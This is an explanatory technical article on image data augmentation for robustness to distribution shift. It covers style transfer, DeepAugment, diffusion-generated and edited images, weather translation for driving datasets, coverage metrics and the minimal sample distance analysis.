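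Increasing the number of styles from 15 to 10,000 helped more than repainting each image three times with the same 15 styles. Simple and intricate paintings scored about the same, between 32.1 and 32.2. Paintings did better than styles taken from the real street photographs, which fits the idea that random styles teach the model to ignore appearance better than the idea that style transfer simulates the test conditions. Mummadi and colleagues found that, for robustness to corruptions, styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as paintings.

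Eisenhardt and colleagues' final method uses 80% repainted and 20% original images and adds random changes of colour, brightness and contrast. With a ResNet-50, the full method raised the average score from 31.5 to 40.7, but the colour and lighting changes alone raised it to 37.9. With a transformer, the full method raised the score from 35.1 to 40.0, while those changes alone raised it to 36.5. Simple colour changes are therefore worth trying first, although they don't always provide most of the benefit.

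Other methods restyle only part of each image. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation*, restyle a region with strong texture and sometimes a random region too. They report better accuracy and robustness than earlier style-based methods.

### DeepAugment

DeepAugment creates new appearances without any style images. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it together with ImageNet-R. It uses networks that take an image as input and produce an image as output, and disturbs them while they run:

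1. Start with a network trained to compress images or to enlarge them.
2. Change its weights at random, for example by setting some to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them.
3. Pass a photograph through the network and disturb the signals at random layers, for example by flipping them or reversing the signs of a random part.
4. Save the distorted photograph with its original label, and choose new weight changes after about 20 photographs on average.

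The classifier trains on each original photograph and two distorted copies of it, one from each network. The effect of a disturbed network depends on the photograph. If the disturbance affects a filter for fine stripes, for instance, it may change a photograph of a zebra a lot and one of a plain wall hardly at all. A fixed operation such as rotation treats every photograph the same way, and combining such operations only mixes effects that someone has already chosen.

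On ImageNet-C, DeepAugment reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 60.4, compared with 69.3 for style transfer and 65.3 for AugMix. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error to 53.6. DeepAugment's two networks complement each other, since the error was 64.0 with the enlarging network alone and 67.0 with the compression network alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that none of these distortions are in ImageNet-C, but some may look similar. The enlarging network cut the error score for pixelation from 77 to 46, while the compression network cut it only to 63. Results on less similar corruptions are mixed. When Siedel and colleagues added DeepAugment to AugMix, accuracy on small-image versions of ImageNet-C-bar rose from 34.0% to 38.1% for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but fell from 58.3% to 57.3% for CIFAR-100.

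The image networks don't need to be trained. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a variant called Noise2Net, which uses networks with random weights and limits how much they can change the image. On ImageNet-R, Noise2Net did about as well as the two trained networks combined.

### Stylised synthetic images

In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues combined style transfer with synthetic images from a diffusion model. They mixed original and synthetic images in each batch, with about 50% synthetic for the CIFAR datasets and 60% for TinyImageNet, and kept the total number of images per epoch the same. They repainted a random share of both the original and synthetic images, each in the style of one of 1,000 paintings, so an image could have a new style in each epoch.

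The best probability of stylising an image depended on the goal. When 70% of the training images for CIFAR-100 were synthetic, accuracy on clean images was highest with 40% of the synthetic images stylised, and accuracy on corrupted images was highest with 50%. On the CIFAR datasets, stylising synthetic images more often than original ones worked better.

The table gives accuracy on corrupted images with and without style transfer:

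| Other augmentation | CIFAR-100-C, no style (%) | CIFAR-100-C, style (%) | TinyImageNet-C, no style (%) | TinyImageNet-C, style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 62.3 | 24.6 | 34.8 |
| Synthetic images | 52.0 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 70.1 | 39.4 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic images and TrivialAugment | 67.1 | 71.6 | 45.6 | 48.0 |

TrivialAugment combined well with style transfer. Adding noise and random erasing, which blanks out rectangles, raised accuracy by another 2.2 points on CIFAR-100-C but lowered it by 0.8 points on TinyImageNet-C. Mixup and CutMix together reduced accuracy on all three corrupted datasets, by up to 2.7 points. AugMix's consistency loss reduced accuracy by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C.

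After 600 epochs of training, the best combinations reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C, although the paper's results table lists the TinyImageNet-C figure as 50.15%. NoisyMix, a strong earlier method that combines AugMix with noise and Mixup, reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% after equally long training.

The advantage on CIFAR-100 nearly disappears on the less familiar corruptions of its C-bar version. In shorter training runs, the best stylised combination had 62.7% accuracy there, compared with 62.5% for the best method without style transfer or synthetic images. On TinyImageNet's C-bar version, the lead was still about four points. Some of this lead may come from extra information, because the TinyImageNet generator was trained on the much larger ImageNet.

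### Why worse-looking images trained better models

Researchers usually judge synthetic images by their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A pretrained network, Inception-v3, converts every image into a list of features. If the real images' features have mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, and the generated images' features have mean $\mu'$ and covariance $C'$, the squared distance is

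$$d^2=\|\mu-\mu'\|^2+\text{tr}\Big(C+C'-2(CC')^{1/2}\Big)$$

For a single feature, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the squared difference between the real and generated images' means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 5 and 1, the FID is $4+1=5$. A lower FID means the generated images resemble the real ones more closely. Style transfer with AdaIN raises FID because it replaces the means and standard deviations of features very similar to those FID compares.

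Stylising all the synthetic CIFAR-100 images raised their FID from 3.3 to 41.1, but the best models were trained with stylisation probabilities that gave FIDs of 9.6 and 13.1. Siedel and colleagues' most robust model trained only on synthetic TinyImageNet images used stylised versions of all of them, with an FID of 39.1.

FID measures how closely generated images resemble the original images, but robustness to distribution shift also benefits from training images that differ from the originals. Exact copies of the training images would have a perfect FID of zero and add no variety.

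Siedel and colleagues also suggest that style transfer helps by replacing the unrealistic textures in synthetic images, which lets the model learn from their well-drawn shapes. In support of this, they found that synthetic CIFAR images benefit from more stylisation. However, if repairing textures were the main benefit, style transfer should help more when the training data includes synthetic images. Without TrivialAugment, it helped less, adding 11.7 points on CIFAR-100-C with synthetic images and 13.4 without them. On TinyImageNet-C, the gains were 5.5 and 10.2 points. The added variety may therefore explain most of the improvement.

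### When style helps to identify the label

Giving images random styles is only safe if their classes can be identified without colour or texture. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite and aerial images lost much of their accuracy when texture was smoothed away, probably because texture distinguishes classes such as fields and residential areas. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets they tested. In skin and tissue images, colour can be a sign of disease.

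Storefronts may be another example, since the colours and lettering of a sign can help identify a business. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business in street photographs from North America. Style transfer raised the error rate from 27.2% to 29.9% on similar photographs and from 56.7% to 59.3% on photographs from France. DeepAugment raised both error rates by similar amounts.

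A model may rely on colours that aren't useful in a new domain. Giving tissue images random styles removes differences in staining between hospitals, but it also removes colours that are signs of disease.

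## Can generated images cover conditions missing from the data?

A diffusion model can turn a photograph of a clear day into one of a rainy night, which ordinary image operations do badly. Training on such images has made driving models more accurate on real night and rain scenes. But the generator must have learned from other images what the missing condition looks like, and where researchers can get those images, training on them directly has often worked better than training on generated ones.

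### How diffusion models make and edit images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, the program mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, and a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture $x_t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb E\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

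The number $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1 (a clean image) to nearly 0 (pure noise), and $c$ is a text prompt. If $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, an image value of 0.5 and a noise value of −1 mix to $0.8\times0.5+0.6\times(-1)=-0.2$. A network that correctly predicts the noise value of −1 can recover the original image value, since $(-0.2+0.6)/0.8=0.5$. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise over many steps, until an image that fits the prompt appears.

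The simplest approach is to generate whole images from a prompt that names the class. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) had a language model write varied captions for each class, generated images from them, and labelled each image with the class in its caption. Some images didn't match their captions, so the researchers kept only the 30% that best matched the class name according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text.

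Editing starts from a real photograph. The program adds noise, but not enough to erase the image, and then removes the noise guided by a prompt. The result keeps much of the original but can differ in ways that rotation or colour changes can't produce. *Advances in Diffusion Models for Image Data Augmentation* (2024) gives an example by Trabucco and colleagues in which the edit changed the graffiti design on a truck.

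Inpainting regenerates only one region, such as the background behind an animal, and leaves the other pixels unchanged. Methods that change the weather in a street scene have to alter nearly every pixel, so they give the generator a description of the layout to follow.

### How strong should an edit be?

The strength of an edit, $\gamma$, sets how much noise the program adds to the photograph. At $\gamma = 0$ the photograph doesn't change, and at $\gamma = 1$ almost nothing of it remains. Because noise hides fine detail first, a weak edit redraws textures, while a strong one also redraws shapes and may move objects. Strong edits therefore add more variety but are more likely to make the label wrong.

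The more alike the classes are, the less an image can be edited before its label becomes wrong. Geng and colleagues edited real photographs with Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model, and fine-tuned a CLIP model on the results. When the task was to tell aircraft types apart, every edit strength they tried lowered accuracy. At strengths of about 0.6 and above, the edits could spoil the engines and rear wheels that distinguish the types. On ImageNet, accuracy did not fall until a strength of about 0.5, and a tabby cat was still recognisable as a cat after much heavier editing.

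This makes night hard to produce by simple editing. A weak edit preserves the large areas of light that darkness would change, so the edit has to be strong, and a strong edit may also remove a distant pedestrian.

### Which images are worth augmenting?

Many studies generate 10 to 30 times as many images as the original dataset contains. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that augmenting only the images a classifier is slow to learn works better than augmenting all of them. To find these images, they trained a classifier for a few epochs, sorted its outputs into two clusters, and took the cluster with the higher average loss. They then made up to five edited versions of each of these images by adding some noise and then removing it. Augmenting 30% to 40% of the training images in this way improved accuracy by up to 2.8% on CIFAR, TinyImageNet and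 ImageNet.

Nguyen and colleagues found that copying the slow images, instead of using edited versions, reduced accuracy when they made more than one extra copy. They explain this with a simplified model in which each image consists of a useful feature and its own noise. Five copies of an image make the training signal from the feature five times stronger, but they do the same for the noise, which the network then memorises. Five edited versions share the feature but have different noise.

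These gains are in accuracy on in-distribution data. The method could also help under shift if the slow-to-learn images show rare conditions, such as foxes photographed at night. It can't help with conditions missing from the training images, because it only varies existing images. Mislabelled images are also slow to learn, and the method would copy each wrong label to several new images.

### Generated backgrounds

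Inpainting can replace a spurious background. In Waterbirds, a test in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, an ordinary classifier does poorly on water birds over land and land birds over water. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses one network to find the bird, another to trace its outline, and a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds, such as a lake, a mountain or a forest, for each training image.

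They don't simply add these images to the training set. Before the classifier learns any labels, it learns to give two versions of the same bird similar features. If $z$ and $z^+$ are the features of two versions, and the $z_n$ are the features of all the other images in the batch together with $z^+$, the loss for $z$ is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z,z_n)/\tau\big)}$$

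where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau=0.2$. Suppose the batch holds two other images, with similarities of 0.1 and 0.3 to $z$. If the two versions of the bird have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is about 0.07. If their similarity is only 0.3, because the network still responds to the background, the loss rises to about 0.86.

Afterwards they train the classifier on labels with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever combination of class and background has the highest loss. The table shows accuracy on the worst such group, on Waterbirds and two similar datasets:

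| Method | Extra images | Waterbirds (%) | MetaShift (%) | NICO++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | None | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR (retrains the last layer on balanced data) | None | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| DaC | Parts of existing images, recombined | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| DDB | Objects edited by diffusion | 88.4 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Generated backgrounds | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

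The improvement over ordinary training is large, but little of it comes from the generated images on Waterbirds and NICO++. DFR, which uses no new images, comes within 0.2 points on both datasets, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Generation has a clear lead only on MetaShift, where it scores 3.4 points higher than the next best method.

Pairing the images also matters more than how many there are. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the pairing step and trained with GroupDRO on the generated images, Waterbirds accuracy was 89.6%, slightly below the 91.6% that GroupDRO reaches on the original photographs. Like AugMix's consistency loss, pairing shows the model which images should get the same answer. Yadav and colleagues' method requires a background label for every training image, which most datasets don't have. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so it is only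 a rough guide to photographs of birds in unusual places.

### Would real images have done better?

The main objection to generated training images is that a generator only returns what it took from its own training data. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. If $T$ stands for the facts that a classifier needs, $D$ for that collection and $S$ for images generated from it, the data processing inequality gives

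$$I(T;S)\le I(T;D)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that two things share. Processing can lose information about aircraft but can't create any. Anyone who can search LAION-2B could therefore look up its pictures of aircraft and leave out the generator.

Geng and colleagues tested this on five classification tasks. They searched LAION-2B for real images whose captions contained the class name or that CLIP judged similar to the class, and filtered them the same way as the synthetic images. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model on either the real or the synthetic images. The table shows results for aircraft, the task where synthetic images helped most. Accuracy was measured using a simple classifier trained on the model's features.

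| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 synthetic | 68.7 |
| 250,000 synthetic | 70.7 |
| 500,000 synthetic | about 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

It took about 33 synthetic images to match one retrieved image. On the other tasks, retrieved images did as well as synthetic ones or better, and on ImageNet, cars and flowers, synthetic images sometimes made the model worse. Adding synthetic aircraft images to the full set of retrieved ones also reduced accuracy.

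Part of the reason was that Stable Diffusion got details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine under each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. Real photographs edited at a strength of 0.5 had many generator artifacts but still had the right engines, and training on them produced a much better model than training on fully synthetic images. Current generators probably make fewer such mistakes, but the test is hard to repeat with them because it requires a generator whose training data is public. In 2024, the early versions of Stable Diffusion were the only modern generators that met this requirement.

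The result is strong evidence against generating images of common objects when a searchable collection of real ones exists. It is weaker evidence against generating images of conditions missing from the data.

Geng and colleagues measured accuracy on standard test sets and left robustness to later work. They suggest that generators may be most useful for combinations that are rare or absent in the original collection. For example, a generator that has learned about snow and fisheye cameras may be able to generate an image of a snowy street through a fisheye lens, even if no such image was available to retrieve.

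The inequality also leaves out information that comes from outside the generator. An edited image combines the generator's knowledge with a new photograph, and a driving scene also includes the positions of every car and lane. LAION-2B may hold thousands of pictures of rainy streets, but it doesn't hold the same street in rain with a three-dimensional box around each vehicle. Someone would have to label the retrieved pictures, which is the expensive part of making a driving dataset.

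A generator can improve a classifier without adding outside information. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) studies generators trained only on the classifier's own training set. Adding their images consistently improved classification, with smaller returns as the number grew. The generator presumably helps as other augmentation does, by producing variations that are hard to memorise. This is a gain in ordinary accuracy, and such a generator cannot learn about a condition missing from its dataset.

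Retrieval also fails when the public collection has few relevant images or the generator has learned from better ones. Hospitals, for example, often can't share patients' images, so there may be nothing to retrieve. Geng and colleagues mention a study that adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images. A classifier trained on the resulting synthetic images did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), by Ktena and colleagues, had earlier applied generated images to tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin conditions.

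Two later tests address missing conditions more directly. *SynGallery* (2026) tested how well a model can recognize individual paintings in visitors' photographs when the training set has only catalogue photographs, taken straight on in a studio. It used the catalogue photographs to generate synthetic views of the paintings hanging in galleries. With 12,403 training images in each case, training on the synthetic views gave a score of 73.47 on a measure of average precision, compared with 67.18 for the catalogue photographs. Synthetic images that matched the test conditions were thus better training data than real images that didn't. Real gallery photographs might have been better still, but museums don't have them for most paintings.

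*CNS-Bench* also reports gains of more than 10% on ImageNet-R after fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on its generated shifts. The renditions in ImageNet-R are real, so the gains extend beyond the generator's own images. However, cartoons and paintings are common on the web, and retrieving some would be an obvious alternative to generating them.

### Turning clear roads into rain, snow and night

Driving is the strongest case for generation, because labels are expensive and bad weather is hard to film on demand. If a generator changes the weather without moving anything, the bounding boxes and lane labels from the clear scene remain valid, but keeping everything in place is difficult.

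Early methods gave the generator a semantic mask, which marks the pixels belonging to road, car, sky and so on. Noguchi (2026), in *AtteConDA*, points out that a mask fixes the area of a road but not the lines painted on it, and the outline of a sign but not its text. Earlier mask-based generators lost lane markings and distorted vehicles. AtteConDA therefore adds a depth map and an edge map. These can conflict, for example where a shadow appears in the edge map but not in the depth map, so the method chooses one of the three guides for each patch of the image. On 3,048 real street images, AtteConDA preserved objects, depth and edges better than an earlier mask-based generator but matched the semantic mask less well.

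Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FrozenDrive*, work with nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras. Their generator receives several kinds of guidance:

1. The program projects the three-dimensional boxes and the lane map onto each camera's picture, which shows where every object and line has to appear.
2. It computes a depth map from laser scans of the scene.
3. ControlNet, a network attached to the diffusion model, uses both to steer the image towards that layout.
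4. A text prompt sets the weather or time of day.
5. While drawing each camera's view, the model also draws on features from the other cameras and the previous frame, so that a car passing from one view to the next keeps its shape and colour.

Jeong and colleagues train ControlNet but leave Stable Diffusion unchanged. The nuScenes dataset has no snow, and when other methods train the diffusion model or additional layers on its scenes, the model tends to lose what it had learned about snow from the web. In a test that prompted for heavy snow, a version with additional trained layers produced only weak signs of it.

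A bounding box can still be in the right place when the generated object inside it is unrecognisable. To check for this, Jeong and colleagues regenerated the nuScenes validation scenes and ran an existing detector on them. The detector scored 38.0 mean average precision (mAP, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms) on the real scenes and 21.9 on the generated ones. For bicycles, the score fell from 36.1 to 9.2. Some of the drop may come from a general difference in appearance, but if many labelled bicycles in a training set don't look like bicycles, their labels are seriously unreliable.

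The bicycles would have been worse without a correction for rare classes. The training loss gives each pixel of an object a weight of $1+0.02\,(o/o_k)$, where $o$ is the total number of labelled objects and $o_k$ is the number in class $k$. Cars make up 44% of the objects and get a weight of 1.05, while bicycles make up 1% and get a weight of about 3. Without this weighting, the detector's score for bicycles was 1.9.

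### Do the gains hold on real bad weather?

Jeong and colleagues trained a driving model, SparseDrive, on ordinary scenes, then continued its training with some of those scenes replaced by generated versions (15% for night and 26% for rain). They tested it on 12 real night scenes and 12 real rain scenes from nuScenes. They compared their method with two earlier generators and with hand-made filters, which darken a picture or draw rain on it by fixed rules. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

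| Source of night or rain images | Night: objects (mAP) | Night: map (mAP) | Night: path error (m) | Rain: objects (mAP) | Rain: map (mAP) | Rain: path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 6.0 | 1.40 | 31.6 | 24.8 | 0.75 |
| Hand-made filters | 7.4 | 6.5 | 1.24 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 0.76 |
| DriveArena | 8.9 | 7.0 | 1.09 | 33.5 | 29.1 | 0.71 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 1.11 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 0.73 |
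| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 21.0 | 0.93 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 0.58 |

The filters did little for object detection at night and slightly harmed it in rain. A darkened daytime picture still has daytime shadows and no headlights, street lamps or reflections on the road, whereas the generated night scenes include such lights. All the generators did better than the filters on detection. FrozenDrive nearly tripled the night score to 18.2, which is still low, and its gain in rain was much smaller. Each condition had only 12 scenes, so small differences between the generators may be due to chance.

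The comparison with filters is still slightly uneven. FrozenDrive's generator trained on the nuScenes training set, which includes 2,863 real night samples and 5,060 real rain samples, so night and rain were not missing from its data. The filters used no real examples. The table also lacks a driving model trained directly on the real night and rain samples. The retrieval objection applies here too, and is stronger than usual because these samples already have box and lane labels. The experiment shows that generated night scenes help a model whose real training data contains only ordinary scenes. It does not show that they are better than the real night scenes the generator trained on, or that they help when added to them.

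Snow was the condition really missing from the data, and the only evidence that generated images can cover it is CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches descriptions of snowy driving. FrozenDrive's scenes scored 0.251, compared with 0.228 and 0.218 for the two other generators and 0.271 for real snow. Jeong and colleagues didn't test a driving model on real snow, and CLIP scores are a poor substitute for that test. All three generators scored higher than real photographs on both night and rain. In rain, MagicDrive-V2 had the highest CLIP score, but training on FrozenDrive's images produced a better model.

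Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, learn weather from real footage of rain, snow and fog. The obstacle is that nobody has film of the same traffic in both clear and bad weather. They get around it by working backwards from real bad-weather video:

1. An image editor removes the weather from the first frame, and a video model extends the clear look to the following frames. The result is a rough, artificial "clear" video.
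2. A translation model learns to turn the rough clear video back into the real bad-weather one. The weather it learns to produce is therefore real.
3. This model adds weather to real clear videos, and the resulting pairs train it to remove weather too.
4. It then removes the weather from the real bad-weather videos, more convincingly than in the first step, and trains again on the improved pairs.

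A further stage of training rewards the model for keeping lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in place. A segmentation model outlines them before and after translation, and the reward is the intersection over union of the two outlines. This training raised the average from 0.54 to 0.69. At those averages, two outlines of equal size would share about 82% of their area instead of 70%, which may still not be enough for small or distant pedestrians.

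Ning and colleagues compute this reward with the weather prompt switched off, because rain and snow make objects harder to outline. This avoids a conflict between realistic weather and accurate labels, since heavy snow hides lane markings that the labels describe. If a generator always keeps the lanes visible, the labels match the images, but the driving model doesn't learn to cope with hidden lanes.

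A vision-language model rated RealWeather's translated videos 4.99 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.82 for the next best method. A general video editor preserved the structure of the scenes best but scored only 2.24 for realism, probably because it changed so little. Ning and colleagues' experiments don't show whether training on these videos makes a detector or planner better in real snow. Zeng and Dong (2026) note in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that improvements in visual quality don't necessarily lead to safer driving.

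### Testing on generated conditions

Generated images can also stand in for a missing condition in a test set. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, checked how far such a test can be trusted. They used camera-trap pictures, where the task was to say whether an animal was present, and turned daytime pictures into night ones. One model had trained on real day pictures only, and the other on real day and night pictures. The table gives their F1 scores:

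| Model trained on | Real day | Generated night | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| Day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.445 |

The generated night pictures gave nearly the same scores as real ones and exposed the first model's weakness. On a test set of mostly day pictures, the first model scored 0.705 and the other 0.694, so an evaluator would have picked the first. Adding either generated or real night pictures to the test set reversed the ranking.

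This worked because the generator had trained on real night pictures from the same cameras. Hashemi and colleagues found that general-purpose image models with hand-written prompts were too unreliable for testing. They also kept generated images out of the classifiers' training. If one generator supplied both the training and the test images, a classifier could do well by learning patterns specific to that generator, such as the way it draws lamps, and its score would be weak evidence of how it performs on real night pictures.

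### Measuring coverage

To see whether generated images fill a gap, Hashemi and colleagues convert every image into the features that a classifier or detector computes from it, and take three measurements in that space:

- **Drift** is the difference between the distribution of the added images and that of real night images.
- **The coverage radius** of an image is the distance within which it has at least 20 neighbours. If night images have large radii, they are thinly scattered.
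- **Completeness** divides the whole space into boxes and gives the fraction that contain at least one image.

For example, with one feature and one neighbour instead of 20, three real night images at 1, 2 and 6 have radii of 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. Adding a generated image at 5 reduces the last radius to 1 and the average to 1. Adding one at 20 instead changes none of the radii, because it is too far from the real night images.

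On the camera-trap pictures, the measurements were as follows. The last column gives the FID, a measure of realism, relative to real night images.

| Added to 100 real night images | Drift | Coverage radius | Completeness | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 3.465 | 0.077 | – |
| Day images | 0.290 | 3.342 | 0.259 | 299.7 |
| Generated night images | 0.104 | 3.115 | 0.335 | 168.3 |
| Both | – | 3.113 | 0.392 | – |

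No single measurement is enough. Exact copies of the night images would have no drift, and enough of them would reduce the radius to zero. Completeness would detect the copies because they would fill no new boxes, but it also rises when the added images are irrelevant, as it did with the day images. Drift and the radius also require some real images of the condition for comparison. If the condition is entirely missing from the dataset, as snow is from nuScenes, those images have to come from another source.

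The measurements describe whole images and can miss details that matter for object detection. Hashemi and colleagues generated night driving scenes with a generator trained on camera-trap images instead of driving scenes. The results had poor drift and coverage scores, but detectors scored about the same on them as on scenes from the well-matched generator. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that both generators blurred small objects, which hardly changes the features of the whole image. Measuring the features inside each labelled box could reveal this blurring.

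### Why realistic images can still leave gaps

Generated images can be realistic, meaning each could pass for a real one, without covering every kind of real image. For example, a thousand realistic pictures of sunny streets don't cover foggy ones. Stylised synthetic images are nearly the opposite case, since they have a worse FID but can train more robust models.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, make the difference precise. Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $Q$ that of generated ones, and suppose that the correct labels follow the same rule in both. If no kind of image is more than $M$ times as common in $P$ as in $Q$, then a classifier's excess error, meaning its error beyond the lowest possible, satisfies

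$$\text{excess}_P(f)\le M\cdot\text{excess}_Q(f)$$

Suppose fog makes up 10% of real images and 1% of generated ones, and nothing else is as under-represented. Then $M=10$, and an excess error of 0.5% on generated images corresponds to at most 5% on real ones. If the generator never produces fog, no finite $M$ exists and the bound no longer applies. The classifier could then be wrong about every foggy image, and we couldn't detect this with any amount of generated data.

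Making the generated images more similar to real ones doesn't remove this problem. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated images and almost always wrong on real ones, even if the two sets are arbitrarily close, as long as some trace distinguishes them. They demonstrate this with 32,200 images that four current generators made as counterparts to real ImageNet photographs. A classifier built to fail in this way had at most 0.5% error on the generated images and 99.25% error on the real ones.

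Ordinary training doesn't search for such classifiers. Odunlami and colleagues trained many networks in the usual way and found that those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. The theory gives a possible reason. If a classifier's log-odds for a class are 2 at a generated image and can't change by more than 4 per unit of distance, its answer stays the same for every image within half a unit. When the true log-odds also change gradually, Odunlami and colleagues can again bound the error, this time by the share of real images that are too far from every generated image for this to hold. A generator that adds imperfect fog still produces images close enough to real foggy ones, but adding more pictures of sunny streets would not help with foggy images, however realistic the pictures were.

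## What predicts which unseen corruptions an augmentation will help with?

An augmentation helps most with corruptions that look like the images it produces, even if a different operation created the corruptions. This similarity predicts error well for most of the standard corruptions, and some methods lose nearly all their advantage on corruptions that look different. A newer theory attributes robustness to how closely the augmented images surround the originals. It suggests why augmentation might help under any shift, but it can't predict which shifts augmentation will help with, and the experiments meant to support it include several clear exceptions.

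### Shifted copies and motion blur

Researchers usually remove the test corruptions from the training augmentations to keep a corruption test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 models with one type of operation each, overlaying randomly altered copies of every image as AugMix does. They then tested the models on motion blur. None had trained on blur, but those trained with geometric operations, such as shifts, did much better than a model without augmentation. Those trained with colour operations did no better.

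Motion blur occurs when a camera moves during an exposure and records the scene at many slightly different positions. An average of shifted copies of an image looks much the same, so training on such averages is close to training on the test corruption, even though shifting and motion blur are different operations.

### Measuring similarity

To study this more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two transformations are. Comparing pixels doesn't work, because two samples of the same noise can differ at every pixel and still look alike. They instead compared the features in the last hidden layer of a classifier trained with only the default flips and crops. The feature of a transformation $t$ is the average change it causes in the features $\hat f$ of a fixed sample of images:

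$$f(t)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\hat f\big(t(x)\big)-\hat f(x)\Big]$$

An augmentation policy produces many different transformations $a$, and a corruption $c$ also varies from image to image. One way to compare them is to measure the distance between their average features:

$$d_{\text{average}}=\Big\|\mathbb E_{a}[f(a)]-\mathbb E_{c}[f(c)]\Big\|$$

The **minimal sample distance** instead takes a large sample $A$ of transformations from the policy and measures the distance from the corruption to the nearest one:

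$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\Big\|f(a)-\mathbb E_{c}[f(c)]\Big\|$$

Suppose the feature is a single number and the corruption is at 10. A broad policy produces transformations at −5, −1 and 9, and a narrow one produces them at 5, 6 and 7. The broad policy's nearest transformation is 1 away from the corruption, while the narrow policy's is 3 away. The narrow policy is closer if we compare averages instead, because its average is 6, which is 4 away, and the broad policy's is 1, which is 9 away.

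The distance from a corruption to the nearest training transformation, called the minimal sample distance, predicted error better than the distance between the averages. Mintun and colleagues trained models on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy training images, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error rate and the minimal sample distance stayed low until the share was almost zero. They suggest that a few noisy images are enough because networks are good at memorising rare examples.

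The bound that Odunlami and colleagues proved for generated images gives another reason. If 1% of the training images have impulse noise, such images are 100 times as common in a test made up entirely of them. An excess error of 0.05% on the training mixture then means an excess error of at most 5% on the test. The guarantee weakens as the share of noisy training images falls, but disappears only when that share reaches zero.

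### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues then took nine basic operations from AugMix, five geometric and four that change colour. Including or leaving out each operation gives $2^9=512$ augmentation schemes. They trained a Wide ResNet with each scheme and measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They also used 100,000 sampled transformations to estimate each scheme's minimal sample distance to every corruption.

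The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It would be 1 if ordering the schemes by distance also put them in order of error, and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated. Among those 12, the correlation was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86) and lowest for snow (0.65).

The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that an average over images may represent brightness poorly because it is a single property that varies a lot between images. When they repeated the test with features from a different network, the same three corruptions had the lowest correlations, and the one for brightness fell to 0.08.

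Some of the correlation may be due to the number of operations in a scheme. A scheme with more operations is more likely to include something close to any given corruption, and its greater variety could itself reduce error. But individual operations had specific effects. Including solarising, which inverts bright pixels, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise, because both put stray bright pixels into an image. It hardly changed the scheme's distance to motion blur, whereas including horizontal shifts reduced that distance.

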